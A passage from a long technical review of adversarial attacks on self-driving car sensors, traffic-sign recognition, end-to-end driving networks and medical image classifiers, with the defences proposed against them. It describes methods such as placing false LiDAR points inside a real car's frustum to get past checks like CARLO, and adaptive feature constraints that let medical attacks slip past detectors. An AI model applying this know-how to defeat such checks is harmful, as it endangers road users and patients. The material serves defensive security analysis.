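- Feature-level fusion uses a neural network to turn each sensor's data into features (numbers that describe patterns), and combines those. Most recent research detectors work this way because it is more accurate. It assumes that the balance between sensors that the network learned from genuine data also suits altered data.
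- Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor and then matches the results. It typically projects the LiDAR's box onto the image, and accepts a match if the area the two boxes share is a large enough part of the area they cover together. It assumes that at least one detector is right, and that the rule for settling disagreements favours that one.

Some systems instead use the sensors in sequence. A camera detector picks out a region, and a LiDAR detector then looks for one object within it. Nearly all research on attacks concerns cameras and LiDAR rather than radar.

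### What redundancy is worth

Suppose that a camera and a LiDAR each miss a pedestrian 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Both miss on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of occasions, so a car that brakes for anything either sensor reports does ten times better than a car with one sensor. Now add a cause that defeats both sensors whenever it is present, which is 5% of the time. The chance that both miss becomes

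0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or about 6%. Improving the sensors separately would hardly help. If each missed only 5% of pedestrians for its own reasons, the total would still be 5.2%.

How hard a vehicle is to fool also depends on the rule for combining its sensors. The table leaves out the shared cause and assumes that each sensor misses 10% of real objects and reports an object that isn't there 10% of the time.

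| The car reacts to an object if | Real object missed | Phantom accepted |
|---|---|---|
| either of two sensors reports it | 1% | 19% |
| both of two sensors report it | 19% | 1% |
| at least two of three sensors report it | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With two sensors, a carmaker can make it hard to hide real objects or hard to create phantom ones, but not both. Adding a third sensor with independent weaknesses mostly removes this tradeoff, which is a good reason to include radar.

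These figures are more accurate for accidental failures than for attacks. Fog affects several sensors on some days, but an attacker can look for something that affects them all and put it in front of the car, which raises the 5% to 100% for that car.

### Attacks that make the sensors agree

Attacking each sensor separately is difficult because the false image and the false LiDAR points have to match at every moment. Khan and colleagues demonstrated such a coordinated attack only in simulation. A physical object avoids this matching problem because its shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR points.

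Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used software to reshape digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car until neither the camera detector nor the lidar detector reported the object. The changes moved points on the surface by about 3.4 centimetres on average. The team counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it.

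The attack succeeded in at least 91 of 100 recorded driving scenes for every object and pair of detectors, and in all 100 for the cone and the bench. Random dents of a similar size worked only 8% of the time. The attack was white-box, meaning the attacker knew the detectors' internals, but toy cars designed against one pair of detectors also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time. In 100 simulator runs with each type of cone, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h always hit the altered cone and always stopped for an ordinary one.

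There is less physical evidence. A detector using a real LiDAR found an altered cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain cube in 84 of 99. The only physical test with both sensors used a scale model about a seventh of full size, and the altered cone escaped detection at 18 of 20 positions. Cao and colleagues didn't test a full-size cone against a car driving itself, and they tested only late fusion with hand-written rules.

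With the best defence they tried, a smoothing filter, the attack still worked 66% of the time, even though it wasn't designed to get around the filter. They suggest radar might help, but an object's shape also affects its radar echoes. Khan and colleagues cite a later attack by Zhu and colleagues in which objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar together.

An attacker can also leave the camera alone and make the LiDAR data agree with it. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first simulated a laser attack that added a phantom car to the LiDAR data without matching it to the camera images. Even with no special defence, three of the four fused detectors accepted the phantom less than 5% of the time. The fourth did worse, probably because nearly 40% of its detections were false even without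 an attack.

The successful attack exploits the camera's inability to measure distance. A car in a photograph could be anywhere along the camera's line of sight, so its possible positions fill a widening pyramid called a frustum. If an attacker puts false LiDAR points inside that frustum, behind or in front of the real car, the camera's image of the car appears to confirm them. A detector that expects one object per frustum may then report the car at the false position and miss the real one.

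Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million of these attacks on seven detectors, four of which combined sensors. For each detector, nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away had at least one arrangement of false points that produced a phantom. At 35 metres, about half of the cars could be hidden from every detector except one. These figures count a car as vulnerable if any of many arrangements works, so an attacker with a single try would succeed less often. But creating a phantom generally took fewer than 20 points, far fewer than attackers can inject into an older LiDAR.

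Moving the points gradually also got past the tracker, which rejects sudden jumps. In one case, a phantom emerged from behind a real car and appeared to accelerate towards the attacked car. The tracker accepted eight of the ten false positions and predicted a collision about a second away. In another case, five false positions over one second made the car ahead on a motorway seem to pull away, which could lead cruise control to close the gap. When the team replayed an attack through Apollo and a simulator, the car made an emergency stop in its lane.

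These attacks assume a LiDAR with predictable timing, and in the team's physical test both the attack device and the victim were stationary. Randomised timing should make smooth movement very hard to fake. But it would scatter the fake points only along the line of sight, so they would stay inside the frustum and still be consistent with the camera image. A test on a newer LiDAR would show how much the scatter helps.

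### When one sensor outweighs the others

Feature-level fusion can fail even when one sensor's data are intact. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked only the camera, using printed patches, and left the LiDAR data untouched. They chose the camera because patches are cheap, although these detectors normally rely more on LiDAR.

The researchers first measured which parts of the image affected the result. Some detectors were sensitive mainly to the pixels on an object, while others were sensitive to the whole scene. In the second group, a patch on the road could hide the pedestrians and cars around it. Such a patch cut the accuracy score of two of these detectors from 0.824 to 0.353. A patch on the object itself worked against all six fused detectors and a camera-only one, cutting the object's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156.

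The patches would not have affected a detector that used only LiDAR. Adding the camera made the system more accurate in normal driving, but it also gave attackers an easier way to fool it. Late fusion that accepts a detection from either sensor would have kept the objects that the LiDAR found, but it would also have reported more objects that weren't there.

The attack requires knowledge of the detector's internal workings. Detectors varied a lot in how vulnerable they were. For example, a conventional patch on the road hid nearby objects from one fused detector but had no effect on another. A carmaker can therefore test for this weakness before choosing a design.

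Fusion also depends on clocks, because a car's cameras and LiDAR work at different rates. Each message carries a timestamp, and the software pairs messages whose times are close. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues consider an attacker who has already broken into the vehicle's internal network. The attacker disturbs the clocks, falsifies timestamps or replays old messages so that the system combines a current image with an old LiDAR scan. Every measurement is genuine, so a pulse fingerprint would not reveal the attack.

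The table shows average precision for detecting cars, out of 100, when data arrive one frame late.

| Fused detector | No delay | Camera late | LiDAR late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |

MVXNet made almost no use of the up-to-date camera image when the LiDAR data was late. A tracking system was vulnerable to camera delays instead, and its accuracy score fell from 82.1 to 22.1 when the camera data was three frames late.

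The detection scores probably exaggerate the danger of a single late frame. MVXNet's test data come from a LiDAR that produces ten frames a second, so a frame that arrives one late is 0.1 seconds old. If another car is moving at 10 metres a second relative to the sensor, its reported box will be a metre out of place. For a car four metres long, the reported and true boxes then overlap by 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. The usual scoring rule for this dataset requires 70%, so the car is scored as missed even though the detector found it. BEVFusion scored about the same whether the LiDAR was one frame late or five, although traffic moves further in five frames, so movement may not explain the whole drop in its score.

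The simulated driving tests are more worrying. Shahriar and colleagues replayed old LiDAR data to the Autoware driving software. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming lorry and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They haven't tried the attack on a real vehicle, where irregular network delays would make the timing harder to control.

Proposed defences include cryptographic signatures, sequence numbers and several independent clocks. These should stop an outsider on the network from replaying old messages. They would do less against an attacker who controls the sensor's computer, because that computer could put a valid signature on a false time.

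### Checks based on physical facts

To pass a consistency check, an attacker has to imitate some physical property of real objects as well as fool the detector. But the check runs on every frame, so even rare false alarms can add up. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so keeping to one false alarm an hour means wrongly flagging no more than one frame in 36,000.

*Solid objects block light.* A phantom made from 200 false points doesn't stop the LiDAR's other pulses, which pass through it and return from whatever is behind. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* uses this in a check called CARLO:

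1. For each detected car, it counts the points behind the car's box and divides them by all the points in that line of sight. A very low share means that the car is real, and a very high share means that it is fake.
2. For cars in between, it divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and works out which ones a pulse must have crossed without hitting anything. If too much of the box is empty, it rejects the car.

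CARLO's second step takes about 100 milliseconds per car, but few cars need it, so the average is 8.5 milliseconds. CARLO cut the average success rate of phantom attacks to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the cars it rejected were phantoms, and all the real ones it rejected were at least 40 metres away. With one phantom in every test frame, it rejected at most about one real car every 200 frames, or every 20 seconds.

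CARLO's designers tested it against an informed attack that shrank the phantom's box to leave less empty space, and the attack failed. Hallyburton and colleagues then found two better attacks. In a frustum attack, the false points lie inside a real car's frustum, and few pulses pass through them because the real car affects what the LiDAR measures there. Of the frustum attacks that succeeded without CARLO, 92% to 100% still succeeded with it running.

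The other attack made CARLO delete real cars by placing false points behind them, so that pulses seemed to have passed through. With random points, this worked in more than 40% of attempts at 50 metres. The defence against phantoms had given attackers a new way to hide real cars, which is an example of displacement to a new goal.

A similar check, ShadowCatcher, looks for the empty shadow that a real object casts in LiDAR data. When Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt it and tested it on realistic detections, it wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of real objects, depending on the detector. The original tests had used the objects' true positions, which a car on the road doesn't have.

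*Objects don't appear from nowhere.* A real pedestrian walks into view, while a crude phantom exists in one frame and not in the frame before. Cho, Cao and colleagues, in *ADoPT*, look for this in the points themselves, without relying on a detector's boxes:

1. The software keeps the last ten frames, which cover about a second.
2. It estimates how each point moved between frames, with a penalty that keeps neighbouring points on the same object moving together.
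3. It moves the old points to where they should be now and lays them over the new frame.
4. It groups nearby points and discards every group that contains an old point. If enough points remain, something has appeared without a history, and the software raises an alarm.

ADoPT detected 95% to 98% of dense phantoms, including pedestrians, and 85% of sparse ones. In the same tests, CARLO did little better than chance, detecting about half of the attacked frames and raising false alarms on 47% of the clean ones. Part of the difference from CARLO's original results arises because the new tests counted frames instead of cars. The new dataset also came from a LiDAR with half as many laser beams, so CARLO may have lost much of its accuracy without anyone designing a new attack.

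ADoPT raised false alarms in 4.5% of frames when tuned for dense phantoms and 9.3% when tuned for sparse ones, or 27 and 56 a minute at ten frames a second. Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce the 27 a minute to about one every 18 minutes if false alarms were independent, but a bush that confuses the software in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. Once the software stores a phantom's first frame, the phantom also has a history, unless the software deletes it at once.

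Each check takes 2.1 seconds on the team's server, and a car at 40 km/h travels 23 metres in that time. A coarser version takes 0.7 seconds and keeps about 87% of the accuracy.

Cho and colleagues tested ADoPT only against phantoms injected into single frames by attackers who didn't know about the check. An informed attacker would start the phantom somewhere plausible and move it smoothly, as Hallyburton and colleagues did when they fooled the tracker. ADoPT also misses false points attached to a real object. Its designers consider this mostly harmless because the car will avoid the real object. The motorway attack is a counterexample, since it starts with a real car and gradually moves its reported position away from its true one.

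LIFE, a defence from 2021, checks that different sensors find the same object in the same place. It matches camera and LiDAR detections as seen from the front. It also uses pairs of cameras to estimate the distance of selected points, looks for LiDAR points that match, and compares each sensor's data with a prediction. An attacker therefore has to produce an object that looks right to the camera and has LiDAR points in the right direction. Frustum attacks use a real car to satisfy the camera and place false LiDAR points in line with it. LIFE's designers reported that it couldn't detect false points behind or very near real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues argue from LIFE's design that their frustum attack would evade it, but they didn't test this.

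PhyScout, from 2024, checks for conflicts between sensors over both space and time. Shahriar and colleagues argue that it would catch crude false signals but miss small timestamp changes, because the software that pairs messages already tolerates slight differences. They didn't test this either. If an attacker delays the camera and LiDAR by the same amount, the two still agree, but both are out of date. Detecting the delay requires a separate reference, such as the car's wheel speed or motion sensors.

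Radar would add an independent measurement of distance and a direct measurement of speed, which these camera–LiDAR comparisons lack. A phantom behind a real car should have no radar echo of its own. In the motorway attack, the radar would show that the car ahead was keeping pace while its LiDAR position moved away. The attacker would then have to falsify a radar echo with the right delay and frequency at the same time as the laser points. However, radar is coarser than LiDAR, so the two often disagree even without an attack, for example when the radar can't separate two cars that are close together. A radar check would have to tolerate such disagreements, and an attacker could keep the false data within that tolerance.

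### What should the car do when its sensors disagree?

When the sensors disagree, the wrong response can let an attack succeed. If the car brakes hard whenever the LiDAR detects something the camera doesn't, an attacker can create a phantom object to force a sudden stop, and the vehicle behind may hit the car. If the car ignores such detections instead, an attacker can cause a collision by hiding a pedestrian from the camera.

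Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, H the harm from hitting it, and B the harm from a needless emergency stop. Braking hard is the better choice if

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B ÷ (B + H)

If hitting the obstacle would be 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever p, the probability that the obstacle is real, is above 1/21, or about 5%. This is sensible, but it means an attacker only has to create a phantom obstacle that raises the car's estimate of p just above 5%. A better detector would do little to change this, because the threshold depends on the relative harms of a collision and a needless stop.

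Less drastic responses reduce what the attacker can gain. Shahriar and colleagues suggest weighting each sensor according to its delay and calculating a confidence score for the combined result. When confidence is low, the car would slow down, leave more space or reduce its level of autonomy. They didn't test these measures, but a rough calculation shows why slowing down early could work. Braking hard at 7 m/s², a car stops in about 20 metres from 60 km/h and 9 metres from 40 km/h, not counting reaction time. Slowing gently from 60 to 40 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes 39 metres and 2.8 seconds.

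If the sensors first disagree about something 60 metres ahead, the car can slow gently until it needs only 9 metres to stop, and still be 21 metres away. By then it has about 28 more LiDAR frames to judge by, and the attacker has had to keep the deception consistent in all of them. If the disagreement starts 20 metres ahead, the car has no room to slow gently and must brake hard or risk a collision. Early detection is therefore valuable even when the first alarm is uncertain.

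CARLO's failure also suggests that when a check flags an object as possibly fake, the car should drive more carefully around the object instead of deleting it. False points behind a real car would then slow the attacked vehicle without hiding the car ahead. The drawback is that more phantom objects will stay in the vehicle's plan, so it will sometimes slow down or steer wide unnecessarily.

An attacker may be satisfied with that. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* points out that a phantom in front of a car waiting at traffic lights could keep it there and block the road. Caution doesn't solve this problem, but a stationary car has more time to check whether the obstacle is real. ADoPT's 2.1-second delay hardly matters when the car isn't moving, and neither does the time needed to run several slow checks one after another. The car could also send its camera images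 to a remote operator, who would see an empty road.

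## Why do published attacks often fail on production cars, and will that last?

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) argued that adversarial road signs would fail against a moving car. It describes driving towards a stop sign with altered printouts attached to it. The detector rarely misread them, because the distance and angle kept changing and the patterns worked only from close up. That protection lasted about a year, because researchers began designing patterns to work over a range of distances, and by 2018 printed signs were fooling research detectors outdoors.

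Today's better evidence comes from the four production models that Wang and colleagues tested, where 28 of 30 attack combinations had no effect.

### Thirty combinations on a car park roof

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models from best-selling US brands. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph limits (one did both), giving five functions to attack. Against each function they tried three published methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, and designed one attack per method on each of two research detectors. All 30 were hiding attacks that relied on transfer. The original teams had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods. On the original research models, the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the published ones or better.

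Someone then drove each car towards the sign three times at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the sign was missing from the car's display when the driver needed it. RP2 and SIB each hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but only when designed on one of the two research detectors. All other tests failed. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. FTE never worked, although its original paper reported a success rate of 89.8% and it had fooled an unnamed commercial car.

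The average makes the cars look safer than they were, because an attacker can pick the best attack. Two of the six patterns aimed at one car's stop-sign function worked every time, so an attacker who tried all six would have found a reliable one. If a function counts as defeated when at least one pattern works reliably against it, hiding attacks defeated one function out of five.

Three runs is also a very small sample, since an attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three about one time in 20. The 84 failures together make high success rates unlikely in general, but they are weak evidence about any one combination. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands, so the true share is probably much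 smaller.

### Cars that store a sign until they pass it

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign in every run. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and the stop sign stayed on the display until the car had gone by. An ordinary tracker keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign's type and location until they had passed it.

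To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool it throughout the approach, because the car stores the sign if it detects it for even one second. Many attacks fail at some distances. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), by several of the same researchers, reports that the SIB attack fooled one research detector about 47% of the time between 40 and 45 metres, and never at any other distance.

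But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. The detector in the car without memory may have been too different from the research models for the attacks to work, though nobody outside the company can check.

### From one frame to a whole approach

Let p_i be the chance that the attack works at moment i of the approach. If the moments are independent, then

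chance of hiding a real sign = ∏ p_i

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − ∏ (1 − p_i)

Suppose there are ten independent moments at which an attack can work or fail. A hiding attack that must work at all ten, and has a 90% chance at each, succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A false sign that needs to work only once, and has a 10% chance at each moment, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The false sign is therefore almost twice as likely to work on the car, even though the hiding attack would be nine times as effective in a single-frame test.

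The moments aren't independent, because the same sticker is there throughout. If they were completely dependent, the figures would go back to 90% and 10%, so real cases lie in between. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) describes an extreme case, in which a red patch on the front camera of a Tesla Model X hid a stop sign. A patch on the lens affects every frame, so the car never gets a clear view to store, but the attacker has to touch the car to apply it.

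The number of moments depends on speed:

number of moments = d ÷ (v × t)

where d is the distance at which the car normally detects the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If d is 30 metres and t is one second, there are about 13 moments at 5 mph and only two at 30 mph. An attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would then hide the sign on 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The team drove slowly for safety, which may have made hiding look harder than it would be on a road.

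Wang and colleagues used these formulas to estimate how far memory would weaken each attack on stop signs. They measured the attacks outdoors on six research detectors and assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

| Hiding attack (transferred) | Success in its own paper | Six research detectors, per frame | Same detectors with sign memory (estimate) | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
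| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 39.1% | 12.6% | 2 of 30 |

So memory alone could explain much of the gap between the papers' results and those on production cars. For stop signs, attacks succeeded in 2 of the 12 production combinations (17%), close to the estimate. The agreement may be luck, since one of those two cars had no memory. For speed limit signs, all 18 combinations failed.

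The estimate overstates the car's safety because it counts an attack as a failure if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it. At 30 mph, even hard braking takes about 13 metres, so recognising a stop sign from 8 metres away is too late. RP2, an attack designed with full access to the detector, hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres and in 65% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. If the car has one chance to recognise the sign every five metres, the attack has a 0.65% chance of hiding it all the way, but a 65% chance of hiding it until the car is 15 metres away.

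### A false sign has to work only once

SIB has two versions, one that hides a sign and one that creates a false sign. The hiding version looked about three times as effective as the false-sign version when tested frame by frame on the detector SIB was designed for. With memory included, Wang and colleagues estimate that hiding succeeds 45% of the time and the false sign 88%. On other detectors, the figures are 12% and 64%.

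They didn't test false signs on their four cars, but two of the researchers later joined a team that did test false signs on cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that resemble logos or street art but are detected as road signs. They drove cars from two leading brands past the posters ten times for each scenario, moving the car away after each run to clear its memory. In 97% of runs, the display showed a false 5 km/h limit or a false warning of children crossing. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the posters for a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one.

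Production cars are therefore much easier to fool than the rooftop tests suggested, at least with false signs. Memory is probably only part of the reason. The posters also transfer far better than older attacks, fooling eight research detectors 83% of the time on average in digital tests, compared with 17% for SIB's false stop sign. Ma and colleagues had no car without memory for comparison. They also don't name the brands, so their cars may differ from those in the rooftop tests.

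They also recorded only what the display showed, and a false sign on the display doesn't necessarily make a car brake. In a driving simulator, their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. SIB's never did, because the car recognised it only at short range, too late to affect the driving.

Memory also changes how much other defences help. A hardened detector can defeat a hiding attack by recognising the sign once during the approach, but it has to reject a false sign every time. If it halves the chance of a false detection from 10% to 5% at each moment, the false sign still has a 40% chance of succeeding over ten moments.

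A carmaker could require several detections before the car stores a sign. With the same ten moments as before, this is what happens:

| Detections needed to store a sign | Hiding attack succeeds | False sign succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |

As with two sensors, making one attack harder makes the other easier. A map could help with both, since the car could check the map when it reads a 5 km/h limit on a motorway or detects no stop sign at a junction where one is recorded. Wang and colleagues found 13 US brands that offer sign recognition, but saw evidence for only one that the system uses anything besides the camera. Maps don't include every temporary sign, though, so the car would still have to obey some signs that it can't confirm.

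### What an attacker can wear down

Sign memory protects a car even when an attacker knows exactly how it works, because the attacker still needs a pattern that hides the sign at every distance that matters. But this protection may not last. By the estimate above, SIB hides a sign 45% of the time when its designer has full access to the detector, and its designers weren't trying to beat sign memory. An attacker who was trying to would focus on the distance where the pattern works least well, instead of on its average performance. No published hiding attack seems to have been designed this way yet.

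The rest of the protection probably comes from outsiders not knowing which network a car uses. That protection lasts only until someone finds a pattern that works, and the pattern may work on every car with the same camera and software. The search doesn't take long. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to test 14 signs, 12 of them attacks, three times each.

If each new pattern had an independent 6.67% chance of working, an attacker would have a 56% chance of at least one success with 12 patterns and an 87% chance with 30. These figures probably overstate the attacker's chances, since four of the five functions resisted everything and may continue to. But they also assume that the patterns never improve, and the 2025 posters were much better than the older ones.

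An attacker can also reverse-engineer the car's software. If they recover the network itself, they no longer need an attack that transfers from another model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes how Tencent's Keen Security Lab reverse-engineered a Tesla and found weaknesses in how it processes camera images. In one test, the lab triggered the automatic wipers by showing visual noise on a screen in front of the car.

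Robotaxis are harder to study in private, because an attacker can't rent one and take it to an empty roof. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of adversarial inputs on a working robotaxi, but anyone can watch how they behave in traffic. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that a man in Denver has been stopping Waymo cars by pulling in front of them and then trapping them with cones, which they treat as marking a no-go zone. He didn't need to know anything about the software to do this. The cars identify the cones correctly, so this isn't strictly an adversarial input, but it resembles a false sign in that the car obeys an object that shouldn't be there.

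### One network from camera to steering

The memory that Wang and colleagues found depends on a separate sign recogniser that can store a sign and its location. A network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may have no such store. It may learn to retain a sign for a while, but no explicit rule makes it do so until the car has passed. Hiding a stop sign for a second at the right moment might then be enough to make the car miss it, while a brief false sign might have less effect. Researchers could help settle this with a simple version of the rooftop test, by showing the car a stop sign, taking it away and checking whether the car still stops. No one appears to have published such a test on a production car of this kind.

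So far, the evidence on these networks comes from simulation and recorded video. *AD²* attacked two research systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated 1.1-kilometre route, disturbing their cameras but not their other sensors. Each car's driving score is the percentage of the route it completes, reduced by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Constant blur, which imitates the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser, cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.1 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. When the blur affected only one frame in 11, or about two a second, Transfuser's score still fell to 36, but Interfuser's fell only to 70.

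*AD²* attributes Interfuser's smaller losses to its separate safety controller. But the controller also made Interfuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time and scored only 74 without an attack. Scores from one route are also noisy, and Interfuser scored 100 under some attacks.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used changes that are much harder to see. Their attacker can compute gradients through the part of the network that processes images, but not through the part that plans the driving. The attack succeeded 69% to 88% of the time on Transfuser and a newer model, SimLingo. An attack counts as successful if the car collides with something, leaves the road or strays too far from its lane.

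Transfer was much weaker. Attacks designed on SimLingo worked on Transfuser 12.8% of the time, and attacks designed on Transfuser worked on SimLingo 46.7% of the time. The second figure is doubtful, because all six methods in the comparison scored between 45% and 51% in that direction, including one that scored only 7% to 15% on Transfuser. SimLingo may simply perform poorly on images from Transfuser's dataset, and Zeng and colleagues give no figure for unaltered images. If these results are any guide, keeping a carmaker's network private would still give it some protection.

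In a simulator, altering one frame in ten cut the share of the route that SimLingo completed from 100% to 17%. Hiding a stop sign in one frame out of ten would not affect a car that stores the signs it detects. The two attacks have different goals, but the contrast shows that a system could lose this protection if a few altered frames can change its steering. A simulator can be paused while each altered image is made, which took about 6.7 seconds on a high-end desktop graphics card. On a real road, the attacker would need a much faster computer and access to the camera feed.

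Attacks have had weaker results on real images than on simulated ones. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker full access to the network and computed one faint pattern to add to every frame of a recorded drive. The pattern shifted the steering of two models by an average of 29° and 26° on simulated video. On real video, it shifted a third model's steering by 3.5°, even though it was allowed to be two and a half times as strong. The third model also uses information about motion between frames, which the attack left unchanged, so real images may not be the reason for the difference. Recorded images also don't change in response to steering. In a moving car, the first wrong turn would change the next image, which might correct the error or make it worse.

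The detector in *AD²* is a small network that compares images from three overlapping cameras and from two successive moments. It labels each set of images as normal or as one of three attacks: blur, faint changes that create ghost objects, or coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference. It correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples, which came from a different route from the one used for training. None of the 1,780 normal samples caused a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.17%, which would mean two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second.

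The detector had trained on the same three attacks, and the paper doesn't test it on a fourth. Another method in the comparison, which looks for departures from normal images, caught every blurred image but missed every image with ghost objects. That suggests the detector's perfect score depends heavily on having seen the attacks before. An attacker who knew about the detector would also try to keep the disturbance consistent across cameras and frames.

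*AD²* suggests that an alarm could hand control to a backup system that parks the car, but leaves this for future work. Anyone who could set off the alarm could then stop the car, much as the man in Denver does with a traffic cone.

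## Which defences hold for medical images and signals?

Detectors of adversarial inputs are more useful in medicine than on the road, because a hospital can respond to an alarm more easily than a car can. If software flags a scan as suspicious, a radiologist can read it without the software. For a while, detectors in medicine also seemed to work almost perfectly.

### Who would alter a scan, and from where

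Samuel Finlayson and colleagues made the early case for worrying about attacks on medical systems in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), and again in *Science* the following year. Researchers had already discussed attacks on self-driving cars at length, but hardly anyone had considered hospitals. Much of the argument was that if software helps decide which treatments an insurer pays for, people who profit from those treatments have a reason to fool it.

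Later papers added other motives. A patient might alter an examination to support a false insurance claim, a software company might sabotage a competitor's product, and a clinic might want to justify unnecessary referrals.

Possible attackers include patients who take their own photographs, intruders who reach the archive, and possibly staff who can change files in it. Whoever attaches the electrodes for an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, can also influence the trace by moving them. Access to the archive gives the finest control, down to individual pixels, but the attacker still has to know which pixels to change. Hiding the training images doesn't prevent an attacker from working this out. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which attackers designed their changes using ordinary,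 non-medical pictures.

### Detectors that worked until someone studied them

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions. With the stronger attacks, changing each pixel by at most one grey level out of 255 cut accuracy from around 90% to below 1%. Attacks on ordinary photographs often need changes eight times as large.

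But the attacked medical images were very easy to detect. The team trained a simple detector on features from a late layer of the network, which are the numbers the network uses to summarise an image. The detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, was above 98% in every test. Guessing would give 50%. A detector trained on one weak attack also recognised three stronger ones perfectly.

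Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, worked out why. Suppose a network chooses between healthy (0) and diseased (1), and an attacker wants to turn a healthy result into a diseased one. Let z be one feature in the second-to-last layer, with weights w₀ and w₁ linking it to the two answers, and let p₁ be the current probability of "diseased". The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to z is

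(1 − p₁)(w₀ − w₁)

The first bracket is always positive and the weights never change, so every step of the attack pushes z in the same direction. After many steps, the features are far from those of any real image, so a detector can easily spot them.

But an attacker can keep the features from drifting. Yao and colleagues did this by adding a second goal to the attack, keeping the features in every layer close to those of genuine images with the diagnosis the attacker wanted. The sensitivity that made medical images easy to attack also made their features easy to steer. The table shows how many attacked images each detector caught when it was allowed to reject 10% of clean ones. The attacks changed each pixel by at most one grey level.

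| Detector (model level) | Retina: ordinary attack | Retina: adaptive attack | X-ray: ordinary attack | X-ray: adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 97% | 21% | 100% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Local dimensionality | 100% | 41% | 100% | 2% |
| Support vector machine | 99% | 0% | 100% | 7% |
| Neural network | 100% | 13% | 100% | 1% |

A detector that flagged images at random would catch 10%, so most of these detectors now did no better than chance. On X-rays, the Mahalanobis detector scored every attacked image as more normal than every clean one. A defender could also flag images that score as too normal, but the attacker could then craft images that score in the middle of the range.

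How robust the neural network detector appeared depended heavily on the quality of the adaptive attack. Earlier adaptive attacks, each aimed at one detector's score, had left it with an AUC of about 95%, and a team that had tried only those attacks would have concluded that the detector was robust. The new attack cut the AUC to 60% on retinal images and 33% on X-rays.

The attack still changed about 70% of diagnoses and got past most of the detectors when the attacker knew only the model's general design and could change each pixel by at most four grey levels. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) later extended the work to several diagnoses and to 3D scans, which were even more vulnerable than flat images.

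### Can random noise expose an attack?

In October 2026, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a detector that needs no training and doesn't examine features:

1. The model classifies the image.
2. The software adds faint random noise and classifies the image again. It does this eight times and takes the median result.
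3. If the prediction has moved more than a set threshold, the software raises an alarm. The standard threshold is twice the standard deviation of the movement seen in clean images.

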